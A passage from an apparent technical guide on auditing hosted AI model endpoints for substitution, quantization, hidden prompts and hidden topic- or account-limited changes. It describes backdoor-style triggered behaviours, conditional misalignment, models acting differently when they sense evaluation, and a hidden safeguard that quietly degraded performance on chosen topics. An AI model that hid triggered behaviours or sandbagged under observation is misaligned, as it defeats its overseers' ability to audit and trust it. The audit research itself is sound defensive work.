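Neither test detects 8-bit quantization well with so few calls. The rank-based test did detect LoRA fine-tuning during the first of five passes through 500 training examples.

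On live endpoints, the two tests mostly agreed. The exception was Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, where Model Equality Testing reported a difference every time and the rank-based test did so 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Removing one character shifts all the others, so "The cat sat" with a leading space and the same text without it don't match at any position. Once they restored the space, Model Equality Testing reported a difference only 21% of the time.

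### Resellers of closed models

The rank-based test needs the model's weights, so it can't check a reseller of GPT or Gemini. There is demand for such checks. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models through the seller's own accounts, often in countries the developer doesn't serve, and don't document where they send requests. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers.

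Researchers tested three popular services in detail. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services. The researchers also ran LLMmap, a tool that sends a few specially designed prompts and matches the answers to a database of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed this check, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's.

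Those 11 failures are weaker evidence than the MedQA scores. When another team adapted LLMmap to compare each of 16 endpoints with itself, the test raised 5 false alarms. At that rate, 24 endpoints serving the correct models would produce seven or eight false alarms. A 47-point fall in accuracy is much too large to be noise, though it could come from a faulty set-up. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as support for substitution, not proof, and don't extend their results to the other 14 services.

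### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured those false alarms while testing its own method for checking resellers. The method asks for facts that the reference model only just knows or consistently gets wrong. Common facts don't distinguish models because most models know them, and on very obscure facts even the reference gives a different answer each time. The boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane falls between these extremes, and GPT-5.4 reliably gives it as 126 °C. The answer doesn't have to be correct, as long as the reference repeats it and other models often don't.

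To build the test, the auditor prompts the reference to generate such facts in 15 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. The auditor then asks each question again with different settings and keeps those with stable answers. Usually, the auditor also puts the questions to a cheap model and drops those on which the cheap model gives the same answer as the reference.

The auditor next measures how often the reference's answers differ from its stored ones. Suppose they differ on 6 of 300 questions, or 2%. Because this measured rate could be too low by chance, the auditor uses the highest rate still plausible at 99% confidence, which is about 4.8%. A reseller's endpoint fails if it has so many mismatches that a true rate of 4.8% would have less than a 5% chance of producing at least that many, which in this example means 22 or more.

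Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 commercial endpoints. The method detected the substitution in all 155 pairings where the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms when they tested each endpoint against itself, or in 28 further self-tests in September 2026.

The method missed 13 of the 85 pairings in which the substitute was from a more expensive class than the advertised model. In ten of those 13, the advertised model was the small GPT-4.1 nano. A stronger model can usually answer the questions a weaker one can, so many of their answers match. A dishonest reseller has little reason to serve a better model than it sells, but the gap matters to an auditor who wants to detect any change.

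To test partial substitution, the team replayed stored answers and assumed that each request of up to ten questions went to one model at random. With two rounds of questions, the method reached 95% power once cheap substitutes handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes in the same class, the threshold was 22% to 55%.

Fang and colleagues then audited real resellers and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, and two of those were close to the threshold for flagging. One endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 gave a different answer from the official model on 48% of questions, compared with 4% when the official model was tested against itself. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at two prices. The method flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. That pattern is hard to explain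 by chance, although it doesn't show what the cheaper versions were.

Building the question sets for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total. Each later audit cost at most $0.67, the price for GPT-6 Astra.

### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) shows that even one-word answers reveal a good deal about a model. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, models strongly favour certain numbers. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts. Bruckner used ten such tasks, such as naming a colour or an animal, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The survey covered 165 models and cost $34.44.

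The test uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each answer appears. The divergence is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they have no answers in common. Averaged over all 40 combinations of task and language, the median divergence was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

An auditor has to choose a cut-off between these. With all 40 combinations, the error rate is 7.3% at the cut-off where both kinds of error are equally common. With 16 combinations and 15 answers to each, or 240 requests, the rate is 9.5%. An audit of that size costs a few cents at most, even for expensive models. But an auditor who checked 100 honest endpoints this way would wrongly accuse nine or ten, so the method is better for deciding which endpoints to examine further than for reaching a verdict.

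Changing the host can also change the result. OpenRouter served 31 of the models from more than one provider, which gave 34 pairs of endpoints advertised as the same model. In ten pairs, the distance was larger than between the most similar 5% of different models. GPT-4 from Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.39 apart. Bruckner points out that updated weights, approved quantization and caching can cause such differences.

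One surprising match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and an open-weight Qwen model. They were 0.141 apart, about the usual distance between two samples from a single model.

The test runs at temperature 1, so it suits endpoints where B3IT's low-temperature method can't work. However, the auditor must be able to turn reasoning off, because reasoning changes the distribution of a model's answers. The test therefore can't be used on models that don't allow this, such as GPT-6 Astra.

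### Tool choices and hidden instructions

A host's own system prompt changes the wording of answers even if the weights are the ones advertised. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects text-based tests. It compared five small open-weight models without a system prompt to the same models with each of three prompts: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 comparisons, including three of the five in which the prompt was a single space. The rank-based test made the same error in 8 of the 15.

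Fang and colleagues found the same problem in larger models. With six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and retrieved text, Model Equality Testing raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 comparisons, while their own method raised none.

*AgentProv* instead examines which tool a model picks. Many models can call outside tools, such as a calendar or an email program. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job and makes a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting. Models acquire preferences among tools during training, and a short system prompt rarely changes them. The test uses 20 such situations and 50 requests for each, with the tools in random order. It then adds up the squared differences in each tool's share, as in the yes-or-no example, and applies a permutation test.

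The test distinguished all 630 pairs drawn from 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models, with OpenAI's own API as the reference. When the team replaced the tools' names with random strings, the test still distinguished every pair in a smaller set of 12 models. In the system-prompt experiment, it raised one false alarm in 15 comparisons. That result is promising, but 15 comparisons are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

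Partial substitution makes this test much weaker. Wang and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-4o with answers from the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The test detected the mixture when 60% of requests went to the cheaper model but not when 50% did. For GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the test needed 70% of requests to go to the mini version. The measured distances closely follow the dilution rule. Once the distance between two samples of GPT-4o is subtracted, replacing half of the requests left 29% of the full distance, and the rule predicts 25%.

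Of nine live endpoints for open-weight models, this test accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Five of the nine reported more input tokens than the team had sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues think the text-based tests were reacting to those prompts, but nobody outside the hosts knows which weights the endpoints were running. Counting input tokens is a quick first check. In a wider scan of 75 endpoints, 44% reported counts that differed from those the model's official template would produce.

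A test unaffected by hidden prompts helps an auditor avoid wrongly accusing a host of swapping the weights. But a hidden instruction to recommend one brand of database is also a modification, and a test of tool choices probably wouldn't detect it. An auditor who cares about such instructions should use the text-based tests, which are sensitive to them, and find another way to tell whether a hidden prompt or different weights caused the result.

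### Looking for a few odd answers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both partial substitution and legitimate differences between hosts. It assumes that a host's sampling settings or standard prompt shift all of its answers somewhat, while partial substitution adds a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write.

The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 ordinary prompts and scores them with a local copy of the model. A token's surprisal is the negative of its logprob, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At each position, the local copy also gives the average surprisal to expect and its variance. For a whole answer, the score is:

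z = (total surprisal − expected total) / √(total variance)

In the three-token model from the first section, the surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, with an expected value of 0.83 and a variance of 0.42. A typical 30-token answer contains the least likely token about three times. An answer that contains the most likely token 15 times, the next 6 times and the least likely 9 times has a total surprisal of 36.2, against an expected 25.0. Its z is about 3.2, which would rarely happen by chance.

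The method first adjusts for the host's settings by trying temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 in the local copy and picking the one that brings the average z closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still have a z above 3.

To decide how many are too many, the auditor runs the genuine model locally in 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, including different temperatures, a default system prompt, quantized weights, and penalties that discourage repetition. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that audits of the genuine model exceed no more than 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these counts as the limit. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 in 200.

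Mei and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate on 26 ordinary endpoints for two open-weight models. The worst endpoint failed 6.9% of simulated audits. If the researchers had left out the repetition penalties, the Qwen developer's own endpoint would have failed 27% of the time.

To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitutes with local answers from the advertised model. The table gives the share of audits that detected each substitute for Qwen3.8-27B. Each audit used 200 requests, default sampling and answers of up to 400 tokens.

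| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, which covered both advertised models and both answer lengths. It works better than averaging over all answers because the genuine model rarely produces an answer with z above 3, so the number of requests needed grows more like 1/ρ than 1/ρ².

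The method clearly failed in the last row of the table, even with 400 requests. The previous release writes much like the current one, so few of its answers look odd. The two hosts' results may differ because of their default sampling settings, since a host that rarely samples unlikely tokens produces fewer surprising answers. With short answers and fixed settings, the method detected 10% substitution from the developer's platform 42% of the time.

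The method isn't meant to detect quantization, because it counts lower precision as an allowed configuration. It is less consistent about system prompts. The allowed configurations include a default prompt, but one Qwen host that openly adds its own prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

With the same list of allowed configurations, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test never detected 10% substitution in 200 requests. This shows how much power a test can lose when it has to tolerate differences between allowed configurations. It is weaker evidence about which method is best, because Mei and colleagues, like the other teams, adapted the competing methods themselves, and each team's own method came out ahead overall.

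### Choosing a test

The auditor should decide before testing whether a hidden system prompt or lower precision counts as a failure, because the tests differ most in how they treat these changes. Different results from two suitable tests can help narrow down the cause. For example, an endpoint that fails Model Equality Testing but passes the tool-choice test is more likely to have an added prompt or a formatting difference than a different model. Costs in the table are for one audit at the prices each team paid.

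| Test | What the endpoint must allow | Reference | Cost | Most useful for | Often misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Several text answers to each prompt | Local copy or trusted API | About 250 requests, under $1 | Different models, 4-bit quantization, fine-tuning | Misses small partial substitution; confuses formatting and prompts with a new model |
| Rank-based test | One text answer to each prompt | Local copy | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | 4-bit quantization, fine-tuning, hidden prompts | Misses most 8-bit quantization; can confuse harmless prompts with a new model |
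| Knowledge-boundary questions | Short factual answers | Trusted API | Up to $0.67, plus about $1.20 to set up each flagship model | Cheaper or similarly priced substitutes | Misses some stronger substitutes |
| One-word answers | Temperature 1 with reasoning off | Trusted API | 240 requests, a few cents at most | Quick screening of many endpoints | Wrong about one time in ten |
| Tool choices | Tool calls | Local copy or trusted API | 1,000 requests, under $1 | Different models behind a hidden prompt | Misses substitution of half the requests or fewer in the pairs tested |
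| Temperature-aligned tail count (API-TAIL) | One text answer to each prompt | Local copy | 200 requests, under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on one GPU | Substitution of around 10% of requests | Can miss the previous release of the same model; tolerates most quantization |

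## Testing for changes limited to certain topics or accounts

If a provider modifies the model only for certain requests or accounts, an auditor who sends ordinary requests will mostly be testing the unmodified model. The auditor has to guess which requests or accounts the provider chose and test those.

### Why random testing fails

Suppose a trigger fires on 0.03% of an endpoint's traffic, the share Anthropic estimated for the original Claude Fable 5 safeguard. If f is that share, the chance that n random requests include at least one affected request is:

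1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.0003, the auditor needs about 9,985 requests for a 95% chance of triggering the change at least once. Even if one answer is affected, nothing distinguishes it from the other 9,984.

To detect the change, the auditor needs enough affected answers to move an average. Say the model completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when the trigger fires. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly:

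n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, and 7.85 follows from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. If every task in one group sets off the trigger and none in the other does, about 80 tasks per group are enough. In general traffic, the change lowers the success rate from 80% to 79.994%, so the auditor would need about 700 million tasks per group.

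Most real tests fall somewhere between, because a guess about the trigger can be partly right.

| Share of the test tasks that set off the trigger | Success rate on those tasks as a group | Tasks needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 80 |
| 50% | 70% | 290 |
| 10% | 78% | 6,500 |
| 1% | 79.8% | 630,000 |
| 0.03% | 79.994% | 700 million |

An auditor whose guess is half right can still afford the test. At 1%, hardly anyone could.

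The same arithmetic applies to accounts. If a provider changes the model for 0.1% of accounts, an auditor needs about 2,995 randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance of including an affected one. The auditor must then identify which account is affected. If each account runs tasks that would set off the change, about 36 tasks per account would reveal a drop in success rate from 80% to 60% at the 5% significance level, but about 150 unaffected accounts would also be flagged by chance. Limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires roughly 120 tasks per account, or 360,000 in all.

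Recruiting from the right group helps far more than recruiting more people. If the change affected 30% of accounts at companies that train language models, testing nine accounts from those companies would give a 96% chance of including at least one affected account. These would have to be real customers' accounts, because a provider that works from a list of organisations won't have listed accounts the auditor has just opened.

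### Guessing the trigger

The provider's own documents are the best place to start. To test for the hidden Fable 5 safeguard, an auditor could have written tasks on each area the original system card named, such as chip design. For changes the documents don't mention, the auditor can ask who would gain from them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives the examples of a model that becomes less honest on sensitive questions and one that starts to favour a particular company or government.

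A test may reveal a change limited to one topic without matching that topic exactly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. Without a trigger, the models appeared aligned even when much of the training data was insecure code. They gave more misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and several other coding-related contexts had a similar effect. A task on a related topic may also trigger an imprecise classifier.

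Some triggers need two conditions at once. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B that expresses unusual views only when the user asks about policy and also claims a federal role. If only one condition is met, the model answers normally. An auditor who varies one thing at a time would miss this, but testing combinations soon requires many more tasks. Ten candidate conditions make 45 pairs, so running 80 tasks per pair takes 3,600 tasks, not counting controls.

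Access to the weights doesn't necessarily reveal what triggers a hidden behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter trained to name the three-digit code that set off a hidden behaviour in a modified model. The adapter failed on all 100 test samples for each of five models. The researchers suspect that triggers are harder to find than the behaviours they set off, though they call this partly speculation. Search-based methods have done better.

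### Running a matched test

The most direct test uses tasks that are identical except for the suspected trigger. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is a good example. The security company wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It sent each task five times in each of 121 settings, for 30,250 prompts per model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase and 27.2% of the time with the Tibet phrase.

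That comparison is fairly weak evidence on its own. Each setting produced 250 answers, and a gap of 8.2 points between two groups of that size has a p-value of about 0.03, even if repeated answers to the same task are treated as independent. If 120 phrases had no effect, about six would still pass the 5% threshold by chance. The overall finding is more convincing because CrowdStrike saw the effect with several related subjects, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong. An auditor who screens many triggers should retest the best candidates on new tasks.

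CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so no host could have caused the difference. It was already in the model. An auditor testing a hosted copy of DeepSeek-R1 would find the same gap even if the host had changed nothing, and therefore needs to run the same tasks on a reference and compare the two gaps:

excess = (endpoint, control − endpoint, trigger) − (reference, control − reference, trigger)

If the endpoint falls from 80% to 60% on the trigger tasks and the reference falls from 80% to 75%, the excess is 15 points. The subtraction also removes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks, as long as it affects both models equally. This matters when the trigger is the subject of the task and the auditor can't add or remove a phrase. The subtraction adds noise, so detecting a 20-point excess takes about 140 tasks in each of four groups, instead of 80 in each of two.

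The auditor rarely knows the size of the effect beforehand, so a small pilot helps to decide how many queries to send. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses such a pilot to audit gateways that resell several companies' models. Before the main test, its method, IRIS, estimates how much information an endpoint's answers carry and calculates the number of queries needed. It can also estimate what share of requests the gateway diverts, but only if the auditor has already recorded the substitute model.

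The auditor should then send all the trigger and control tasks in a single random order. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) repeatedly gave the same physics task to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o and found that its accuracy varied with the hour and the day of the week. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4.1's results were fairly stable over five days, although it responded faster at the weekend. Such cycles may not affect every model, but an auditor who sends all the trigger tasks in the morning and all the controls at night can't rule one out as the cause of a difference between them.

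Each answer needs a record of its time, settings and reported model. *ZifaMem* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, had to discard a set of Gemini results because Claude had accidentally produced the answers for one condition and the records were not detailed enough to reconstruct the rest.

Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which group they came from. The auditor should first remove the trigger phrase from the answers, since code written for a Tibetan client may mention Tibet in its comments. Automatic checks, such as running the code, avoid this problem. CrowdStrike's language-model judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when compared with a human on 85 answers. If such a judge makes mistakes equally often on good and bad answers, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to about 16, and the number of tasks needed per group rises from 80 to about 125. A judge whose scores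 depend on the word "Tibet" is worse, because it can create a gap where none exists.

The tasks should look like ordinary work, and the auditor should assume that the provider can read them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

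### Differential probing

An auditor without a good guess can search more broadly. Ferrara proposes a method called Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing, which keeps the task fixed and varies the request along five axes:

- **Prompt pattern:** particular words or formats, such as multiple choice
- **Metadata:** the API address, request headers or system prompt
- **Actor identity:** signs of who is asking, such as a researcher or a corporate customer
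- **Distribution fingerprint:** whether the inputs as a whole resemble a known test
- **Oversight signature:** hints that somebody is monitoring or evaluating the model

The auditor could ask the database question from the first section as a multiple-choice question, send it through a different API address, present it as coming from a bank, place it among well-known benchmark questions, or mention that an evaluator will read the answer. The auditor then measures how much each change affects the answers and compares that with the variation between identical requests. Small differences for all five changes suggest that none of them is a trigger, while a large difference for only one suggests what to investigate next.

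Ferrara presents this as a research agenda and reports no test of it. The axes come from a theory of models that behave differently during evaluation, so an auditor looking for commercial targeting would have to add subjects and customer types. The auditor will miss any trigger on an axis that isn't varied, and any trigger that needs two axes together. Testing five axes at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

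Training can make a model respond differently to different people, so a large number from probing isn't necessarily a sign of a hidden switch. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was more likely to give poor answers to questions in minoritised English dialects, and that typing errors made this worse. In probing, this would show up as a strong response to prompt wording, even though Amazon may not have caused it deliberately. Where a reference exists, running the same probes on it would help here too.

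Searching through many possible triggers takes fewer tests if each test covers several of them. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe et al., 2014) used this idea to identify which emails, viewed products or videos led to a particular advertisement or recommendation. It compares accounts that contain overlapping selections of the same data.

In a simplified version, suppose an auditor suspects that one of seven account traits triggers changed answers. Account A gets traits 1, 3, 5 and 7, account B gets 2, 3, 6 and 7, and account C gets 4, 5, 6 and 7. If A and C receive changed answers but B doesn't, the trigger must be trait 5. Three accounts can separate seven traits this way, and ten could separate 1,023. Noise raises the number of accounts needed, but Lécuyer and colleagues showed that under realistic assumptions it still grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs (here, traits). XRay's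 precision and recall were 80% to 90% on Gmail, Amazon and YouTube. XRay assumes that the service doesn't try to frustrate the audit, but a provider hiding a change might, for example by identifying the test accounts and disabling them.

### Comparing accounts

Researchers have long audited search engines, shops and social networks by comparing what different accounts see. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) created accounts that differed in one feature and ran the same searches from them at the same time. A duplicate of the control account showed how much results varied between identical accounts. They also recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, and found that personalisation changed 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's. In the controlled tests, only being logged in and the location of the IP address had a measurable effect,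 while browsing history and search history did not.

The smallest useful test of a hosted model uses three accounts. Two are identical, and the third has the trait in question, such as an email address at an AI company. If the third account's responses differ from the first's by no more than the second's do, the test has not detected a change tied to that trait.

One such trio can easily mislead, because providers try out new versions on random groups of accounts. If a provider gives a new version to 5% of accounts, two accounts chosen at random have a 9.5% chance of being on different versions. Sending more requests from the same accounts only makes this accidental difference look more certain. The auditor needs more accounts, and should shuffle whole accounts in the permutation test instead of single answers. Six accounts can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a perfect separation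 has a two-sided p-value of 10%. With four accounts in each group, there are 70 ways, and the p-value can fall to 2.9%.

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) presents AdFisher, a tool built on this reasoning. AdFisher gives a trait to one group of simulated users but not another, and compares only users that run at the same time. A classifier then looks for any pattern in the advertisements that separates the groups, and a significance test checks that pattern on data the classifier hasn't seen. The auditor therefore doesn't have to know beforehand what the difference will look like, which would be just as useful with a chatbot. In one experiment, Google showed advertisements from a career-coaching agency promising large salaries more often to simulated men than to simulated women. The researchers could not establish whether Google or an advertiser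 was responsible. They also stress that such experiments can show that an effect exists but cannot rule one out.

Volunteers are an alternative to simulated users. In September 2025, *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) had volunteers fill the same basket from the same shop at the same time on the delivery service Instacart. Of the items, 74% had more than one price, and the gap between the highest and lowest price of those items averaged 13%. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not explain who paid more. This fits a random price experiment better than targeting, and Instacart owned software for running such experiments. In December, Instacart said it was ending the programme (Fortune, 2025).

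The study is encouraging for auditors because a few hundred members of the public exposed a practice that no single shopper could see. But only 193 of the 437 participants sent usable data, even though each only had to photograph some prices. A model audit would require much more work from its volunteers, because measuring a model's success rate takes dozens of answers, whereas one screenshot can establish a price.

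Simulated accounts are easier to control, but they have to look real. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used accounts that each had a fixed residential internet address in the United States, with language and time zone set to match. Early versions of the set-up led to bans and failed address checks. In the final study, TikTok banned only one account, whose address had appeared to be outside the United States.

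AI agents can now operate such accounts in large numbers, but an agent may have habits of its own, such as clicking on political stories more than a person would. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares each simulated person only with the same person under different conditions. The agent's habits are present in each condition, so they should cancel out.

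False accounts can also carry legal risk, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses. Researchers often hide that an account is a test, because a platform that knew might treat it differently, and that concealment can make the work look like fraud. An auditor should get legal advice before opening accounts under invented names.

### Ordinary reasons why accounts differ

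Memory is probably the largest source of false alarms in chat apps. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same questions into their own accounts. When asked for company recommendations, the models included Tesla in 93% of answers through the API but 35% in users' accounts, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. An auditor comparing a colleague's account with the API could mistake a difference this large for a hidden change to the model. The difference can't all be attributed to memory, since apps also add their own instructions, but simulated chat histories and user profiles alone also changed some answers to factual questions.

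Two test accounts that start out blank can still become different during the test, because ChatGPT may save details about a user without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) documents this with screenshots from January 2026. The auditor should switch memory off, open a new chat for every question, and check the saved memories at the end. Search engines have a similar short-term problem. When Hannák and colleagues searched Google for "hawaii" and then for a clothing chain, the second set of results included the chain's shops in Hawaii.

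Location can affect a model's answers through local laws, search results or the data centre that handles the request. Running all the accounts from one place removes most of these effects, but it can also hide a change that the provider applies only in a particular country. To test for such a change, the auditor needs several accounts in each country, including some without the suspected trait.

A user's subscription plan can determine which model answers, and the app may not show which model it used. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested chatbots' mental health information in June and July 2026 using free, logged-out sessions. This limited personalisation, but it also limited the researchers' ability to record which models they were testing. They warn that paying users may see different behaviour.

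Two people on the same plan could also get different amounts of reasoning because one of them changed a setting weeks earlier. Anthropic changed the default reasoning level in Claude Code in early 2026, and a user's own choice carries over between sessions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

The program that sends the requests can also affect how often a model refuses. LatchBio ran biology benchmarks on Claude Fable 5.1 through two coding tools, Pi and Claude Code. The model refused more often through Pi on every benchmark, and refused 49.3% of the time on one of them. All accounts in a comparison should therefore use the same version of the same tool.

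Server load varies over time, so sending both requests in each pair at the same time removes most of its effect. If the provider gives some plans priority when it is busy, simultaneous requests from different plans will still differ, so the auditor should check whether the difference disappears at quiet hours.

### Why closed models are the hard case

Outsiders have no private copy of a closed model to test on the trigger tasks. If the model completes 80% of ordinary coding tasks and 60% of tasks about training language models, the provider may have weakened it on the second set, or the second set may be harder. Testing more tasks gives a more precise estimate of the 20-point gap but doesn't show how much of it an unmodified model would also have.

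In a discussion under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one commenter predicted that China would need only a few hours to learn the pattern of the hidden safeguard. Another replied that this might not be easy for someone who had never seen the full-strength model do AI research. The second commenter is right about changes that only reduce quality, because a slightly worse training script looks like an ordinary mistake. An inserted phrase or a sudden refusal may be recognisable even without seeing the original model.

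A weaker model can provide a rough estimate of the natural gap. If the previous model scores 70% on the ordinary tasks and 65% on the suspect ones, a 20-point gap in its successor is suspicious. A successor that scores lower than the previous model only on the suspect tasks is even more suspicious. But new models don't improve equally at everything, and a provider could remove most of a new model's improvement on a topic while still leaving it better than its predecessor.

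Comparing with another account is the best substitute when the trigger depends on who is asking. The same model answers both accounts, so task difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. This method can't detect a change if the provider weakens the model on a topic for everybody, because both accounts get the same weakened answers.

An auditor can run the same tasks on another cloud host, which may run the same model behind a different serving stack. If the model does worse on the suspect tasks on one host but equally well on ordinary tasks on both, that is evidence of a topic-specific difference. Equal results on the suspect tasks are weaker evidence that there is no intervention, because the developer may require every host to apply the same one. The auditor needs the ordinary tasks for comparison because hosts also differ for harmless reasons.

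An earlier record helps only if someone saved answers to the relevant tasks before the change. Stored replies to the letter "x" don't help test for changes limited to certain topics, so an auditor worried about particular topics should start saving answers to matched tasks now. No earlier record exists if a new model has a hidden change from its first day, as Fable 5 did. If the provider later removes the change, answers from after the removal can be used for comparison instead. After Anthropic's reversal, however, Opus 4.8 handled the affected tasks, so the public never had access to the unrestricted Fable 5 for them.

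Visible safeguards are easier to study, but they don't remove the problem. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The classifier selected the tasks for Opus 4.8, and they may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the 5.2-point difference doesn't measure the safeguard's effect on performance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, so any such score soon goes out of date.

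Pooled logs from many users let an analyst look for changes without guessing the trigger, as every designed test requires. If thousands of people shared their records, the analyst could look for topics or accounts with unusual failure rates. But users choose their own tasks, so a customer who moves on to a harder project will seem to have a worse model. The analyst can reduce this problem by comparing each user's results on one topic with the same user's results on others, then running a matched test on anything that stands out.

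The best-known attempt to measure hidden degradation in 2026 used one user's logs. In the spring, the user published an analysis of thousands of Claude Code session files, which linked worse results in complex engineering work to a February change that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the change affected only the display and not how much the model reasoned. If so, logs from after the change would contain less visible reasoning even if the model reasoned as much as before. Anthropic denied to Axios that it had changed the default level of reasoning to save computing power.

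The analysis may well have detected a real decline, but it had no fixed tasks and no second account with the old settings, so it could not separate the effects of the display change, the new default and the changing work. It also tested for a general decline, which is easier to find than one limited to a topic. No outsider appears to have published a matched test of a closed model that isolates a hidden change limited to a topic.

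## Asking the model whether it has been altered

People who suspect they are getting a different model often start by asking it which model it is. Asking takes almost no effort and needs no reference for comparison, but the answer is poor evidence because a model cannot look up its own version. It answers from what it learned in training or from text in its context, such as a system prompt that states a name.

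### Asking for a name or version

In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 current models "What model are you?" ten times each through their APIs. Only 8% of the 250 answers named the exact model. Another 56% were correct but incomplete, and most of those gave just the company or model family. The other 36% were wrong. Asking again doesn't help much, because some models repeat the same mistake. All ten times, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 5 identified itself as GPT-5. A customer who believed these answers would accuse an honest provider of substituting a different model.

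Some models identify their family more reliably than their exact model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. Such answers might reveal a swap to another company's model, but not to a smaller model from the same family.

Questions about size and precision work even less well. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to four open-weight models and their 8-bit versions, 500 times each. At best, the models gave their family and developer. Their answers about parameter count or quantization were right less than 5% of the time, and they often refused or made up a figure.

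A provider can also dictate the answer with a system prompt. Cai and colleagues gave models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families a system prompt stating that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. Most answers followed the prompt, although a few contradicted it, including one that named Mistral AI as the developer. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) used a system prompt of the kind a reseller might add, and every substitute claimed to be the advertised model. Without such a prompt, DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. The name a model gives therefore can't establish whether another model has been substituted. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) left version questions out of their audit of API gateways, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, because system prompts can so easily fake the answers.

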